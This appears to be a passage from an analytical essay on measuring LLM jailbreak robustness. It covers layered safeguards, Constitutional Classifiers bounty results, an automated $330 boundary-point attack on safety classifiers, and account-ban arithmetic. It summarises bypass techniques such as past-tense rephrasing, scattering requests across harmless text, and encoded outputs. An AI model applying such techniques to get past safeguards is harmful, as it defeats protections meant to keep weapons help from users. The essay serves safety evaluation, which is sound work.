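
Schwinn and colleagues give this objection considerable support. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes failed under simple color changes or different weather. People found that phrasing a request in the past tense or a polite tone could get past a language model's refusals, and automated searches had missed both methods.

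The toy problem was useful because it let researchers settle disputes. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a defense from a leading security conference whose classifier became more accurate when the attack followed the gradient in the direction that should have raised the loss. The speaker reversed the direction, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%, compared with about 92% on unaltered pictures. Clear labels and a clear limit on how much a picture could be changed hadn't prevented a bad test, but they made the correction easy to verify.

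Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make progress on well-defined problems, they have little hope with vague ones. This doesn't quite follow, because a formal problem can be harder than the practical one it represents. The pixel problem requires a classifier to withstand an attacker who has its weights and unlimited tries, while a company's chat service may face much weaker attackers.

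The obvious text counterpart to the norm ball is a suffix of 20 tokens. Like the norm ball, it would be a necessary test, because any real attacker can add 20 tokens, so a model that fails it is vulnerable. Passing it would show much less, because a defense like erase-and-check, which comes close to solving the suffix problem by deleting the suffix, could lead a leaderboard based on this test while doing little against reworded requests.

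Counting changed tokens is a much less reliable way to tell whether two requests mean the same thing than measuring brightness changes is to tell whether two pictures show the same thing. Changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range leaves a cat recognizable, but changing 20 tokens can replace an entire request of average length with a different one. A smaller limit would exclude most paraphrases and still let the attacker add the word "not", which can reverse a request's meaning.

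Bounded problems are more useful for comparing attacks than for ranking defenses, and Schwinn and colleagues propose using them in close to this way. One of their examples is explicit instructions to use slurs, where a program can detect success far more easily than it can judge harm in general. The results of *Claudini* support this approach, because search programs developed on an artificial task also beat published methods on a defended model. A developer would still have to choose the right loss for a real attack.

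## Attacker effort and layered safeguards as grounds for a safety claim

Developers of leading models no longer claim that their models are impossible to jailbreak. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any deep learning model. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without changes for each one. OpenAI says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

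This is a claim about cost. People often read two other claims into a low attack success rate, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that no attack exists needs a proof covering every permitted input.

The claim that attacks are rare needs a representative sample of inputs and a reliable judge. It may describe ordinary use well, but attackers don't choose prompts at random, and many people can use a rare prompt once someone posts it online.

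A claim that attacks cost too much requires estimates of the cheapest attack's price and of how much likely attackers would spend. Testers can only put an upper limit on the price, because someone else may find a cheaper attack. If their search is weak, they will overestimate the price, just as they would overestimate a classifier's robust accuracy. How much attackers would spend depends on who they are, so it cannot be estimated by testing the model.

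### What surrounds the model

Most of the tests in earlier sections attacked a model alone or with one added defense. A company's chat service has several layers of safeguards, and most of them make both attacks and outside testing harder.

| Layer | What it costs an attacker | What it hides from outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | One attack has to get past the model and every classifier | Which part blocked an attempt, and how close the attempt came |
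| Account bans | New accounts, and slower, more careful attempts | Whether a longer search would have worked |
| Rate limits | Time, or more accounts | The same |
| Secret policies and designs | Queries spent on working out the rules | Whether a failed attack was aimed at the right component |
| Rapid patching | A new search after each fix | Whether last month's result still holds |

Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the model's own training. In one of OpenAI's tests without them, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of jailbreak prompts on high-risk biology. That figure exaggerates the model's weakness, because OpenAI had generated the prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that with its safeguards on, the model withstood every attack tried, and that testers found no universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000.

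### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented layered defense is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of subjects that are permitted, such as high-school chemistry, or forbidden, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each subject, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them or turn them into jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on this text. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token.

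Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six.

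Sharma and colleagues think that even those nine reports overstate the danger. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the grading, by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that happened to earn points. The contest also exposed a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifiers alone would not have found this error.

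However, the evidence of robustness against human attackers comes from a different system than the evidence of practicality. The prototype that the 183 people attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, but Anthropic tested it with automated jailbreaks instead of human attackers. Those jailbreaks succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers.

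People later spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the classifiers in a public challenge, and one of them found a fully successful attack.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a request across a long, harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in a code that the output classifier could not interpret without the prompt. Such tricks also made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between those two scores suggested to Cunningham and colleagues that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

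Their first remedy was an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. To save computing power, they then put a less demanding classifier in front of it. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, which takes almost no computing power to run. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. The table shows what paid attackers found. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

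| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Added computing (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

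The savings in computing are large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break per query, a split of the 14 vulnerabilities at least this favorable to the newest would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The bounty rules and questions also changed between tests. The zero count for the two-stage system covers only the bounty program. Outside it, experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort.

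### An attack for $330

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers. The attack's only feedback was whether the classifier blocked each query. It found text that, when put before a harmful question, made the classifier let the question through. The attack also used a separate jailbreak for the model itself, which people had developed earlier. The institute considers jailbreaking the model much easier than getting past the classifier.

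The search took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. The average score on new harmful questions, graded for specific technical details, rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% once the researchers added basic prompting strategies. Anthropic confirmed the attack would have met its bounty program's standard for a universal jailbreak. A similar search against the input classifier OpenAI used for GPT-5 cost $210 and reached 75.6%.

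The $330 figure leaves out most of the effort a real attacker would need. The institute's researchers took months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute's researchers also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans.

### What a ban changes

Suppose each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of getting a harmful answer, and the provider closes an account after $k$ failed attempts. An attacker with $m$ accounts then succeeds with probability

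$$1-(1-p)^{km}.$$

With $p = 0.5\%$, the results are:

| Failed attempts before a ban | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 22% | 92% |
| 20 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 100 | 39% | 99% | over 99% |

Closing accounts after 20 failures instead of 100 cuts a casual attacker's chance of success from 39% to 10%. It hardly affects someone who can get 100 accounts, unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

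The institute's attack does not fit the formula, because each query helped improve the next. The attacker would lose an account to a ban but keep the progress already made. If each account lasted 100 queries, 660,000 queries would take 6,600 accounts. At an invented price of $5 each, the accounts would cost $33,000, a hundred times the published figure. The institute therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each exchange separately.

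Banning accounts does much less once an attacker has found a working jailbreak. If the jailbreak works half the time, an attacker with one new account and five tries will almost always succeed. The provider therefore has to detect and interrupt the search for a jailbreak, or find and patch the jailbreak before others use it.

Developers also argue that the protection from several barriers compounds. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that causing severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, with safeguards throughout the chain. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a project with many steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. The chance of getting detailed answers at all steps of a ten-step project is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and the attacker can't retry them. A universal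 jailbreak violates the independence assumption, because if it gets past the safeguards at one step, it will probably do so at the next.

### Measuring effort

The total hours spent in a contest do not measure how long one attacker would need to find a jailbreak. The 4,720 hours in Anthropic's first contest were spread over 183 people, or about 26 hours each. In later tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers reported that the four universal jailbreaks of the older classifiers took 27 hours on average. A contest can therefore total thousands of hours even if few participants worked long enough to find a typical break.

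A failed search can still give a lower limit, under strong assumptions. The newest version of the classifiers withstood an estimated 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak. If breaks arrive at a steady average rate of one every $T$ hours, the smallest $T$ compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$e^{-1736/T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{1736}{\ln 20} \approx 580 \text{ hours}.$$

This limit applies only to attackers like the ones in the program. Experts with better tools may succeed at a much higher rate, as they apparently did against the two-stage version.

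Results from elsewhere also show that the outcome of safety testing depends heavily on the attacker. OpenAI told SC Media that GPT-5 had gone through about 5,000 hours of red teaming (simulated attacks) before its release in August 2025, but at least three groups soon reported jailbreaking it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT as of May 2026.

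The effort needed for a jailbreak also depends on the request. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of that team put the time to jailbreak one model at about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms. A developer who reports only the first figure has said little about how well the model refuses other harmful requests. Still, Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute needed for a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

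In an example from the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025), a developer supports a safety claim by measuring how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then modeling how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. The developer repeats the measurement after release, since a new technique can suddenly reduce the effort needed. This approach is useful because it puts the assumptions about attackers in writing, where others can dispute them.

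### System cards in the second half of 2026

The GPT-6 Astra card, from September, reports tests of the model alone and of the whole system. One test of the model alone is a static set of jailbreak prompts, with 95% confidence intervals for the share of prompts refused:

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) |
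| Cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |

The intervals are useful, but they cover only sampling error. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, which guards against the simplest kind of overfitting. But the attackers wrote all the prompts against earlier models, so the table doesn't measure how well Astra would resist prompts written against it.

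An adaptive test comes closer to that. Attacking models converse with Astra and change their approach based on its answers, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. OpenAI plots the result against $n$. This suits a claim about attacker effort because readers can see how quickly protection falls as attempts increase, although the number of attempts doesn't measure the money or hours of skilled work an attack would take.

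To test the whole system, OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks and ran automated searches for new ones. The measured part of the search used about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, and the attackers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. They found new jailbreaks that gave help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against these. Four private companies also attacked the system and could see which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that both got forbidden help and preserved the model's abilities. The card doesn't give the companies' hours or number of attempts, so their failure can't support even a rough limit like the 580 hours above.

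OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Yet according to Penligent, a security company that summarized the GPT-5.6 card, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

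The leaderboard's testers found no universal jailbreak for this same model under $14,000. Both results can be right. The leaderboard's attacks may have been weaker, and its testers worked after OpenAI had blocked the attacks reported before launch. In that case, $14,000 is what one team with particular methods spent before giving up, and a more skilled team might have found a jailbreak for less.

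The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raises the question of whether robustness figures for different models rest on the same definition of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that safety classifiers interrupted 5% of tasks on one benchmark, down from 42%, with little change in measured robustness. The classifiers may have improved, but some of the drop may also come from a narrower definition of misuse, because NeuralTrust, another security company, reports that Anthropic had also begun to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. A reader comparing robustness figures across models therefore has to check whether the same uses were prohibited.

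### Is a costly attack good enough?

On the strict view, the effort needed to invent an attack does not support a safety claim. A cipher that someone can break with $330 of computing is broken, however long the method took to invent, because later attackers can copy the method. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power for a similar reason.

Secrecy makes the objection stronger. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their classifiers to protect the system, and OpenAI's public card summarizes a fuller internal report. Outsiders who fail to break such a system can't tell which part stopped them or whether a slightly better attack would have worked. Carlini and colleagues allow secrets that are easy to replace, but a classifier's weaknesses don't qualify, because retraining takes work and may not remove them. The institute's attack needed no inside knowledge of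 the classifier's design or weights.

Defenders of the layered approach reply that their safeguards are meant to stop particular attackers. The AI Security Institute notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist people with less skill and smaller budgets, who would struggle to carry out an attack like the institute's. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, told WIRED that a major misuse incident in the near future would almost certainly involve a system without the best available safeguards.

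Each view is reasonable for different harms. If an attacker needs one set of instructions, a ban the next day comes too late. If the attacker needs the model's help for weeks, as in a long intrusion into a computer network, detection on the third day may prevent most of the damage. Delay helps only if the provider uses the time, so a claim based on delay should report how quickly the provider detects and stops attacks.

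Privileged testing partly solves the problem of secrecy. OpenAI has given the institute unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, the safety monitors' reasoning, and the ability to switch off individual protections. With that access, testers can attack one layer at a time to find out which ones work. But the public still has to trust a small group of testers that the developer chose. Adam Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, runs the leaderboard and also tests models before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that developers dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks and decide on their own when to fix them.

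The severity of a jailbreak was at issue in June 2026, when the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about three weeks. Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply an exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, and that the company trained a new classifier to block the technique. Under Anthropic's draft scale, described by SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak is severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or substantially reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs.

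That is a sensible measure of added harm, but it makes a model's safety depend on its competitors. The leaderboard's testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for a small fraction of what they spent trying and failing to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker will use the models that are easier to break if they are capable enough for the task.
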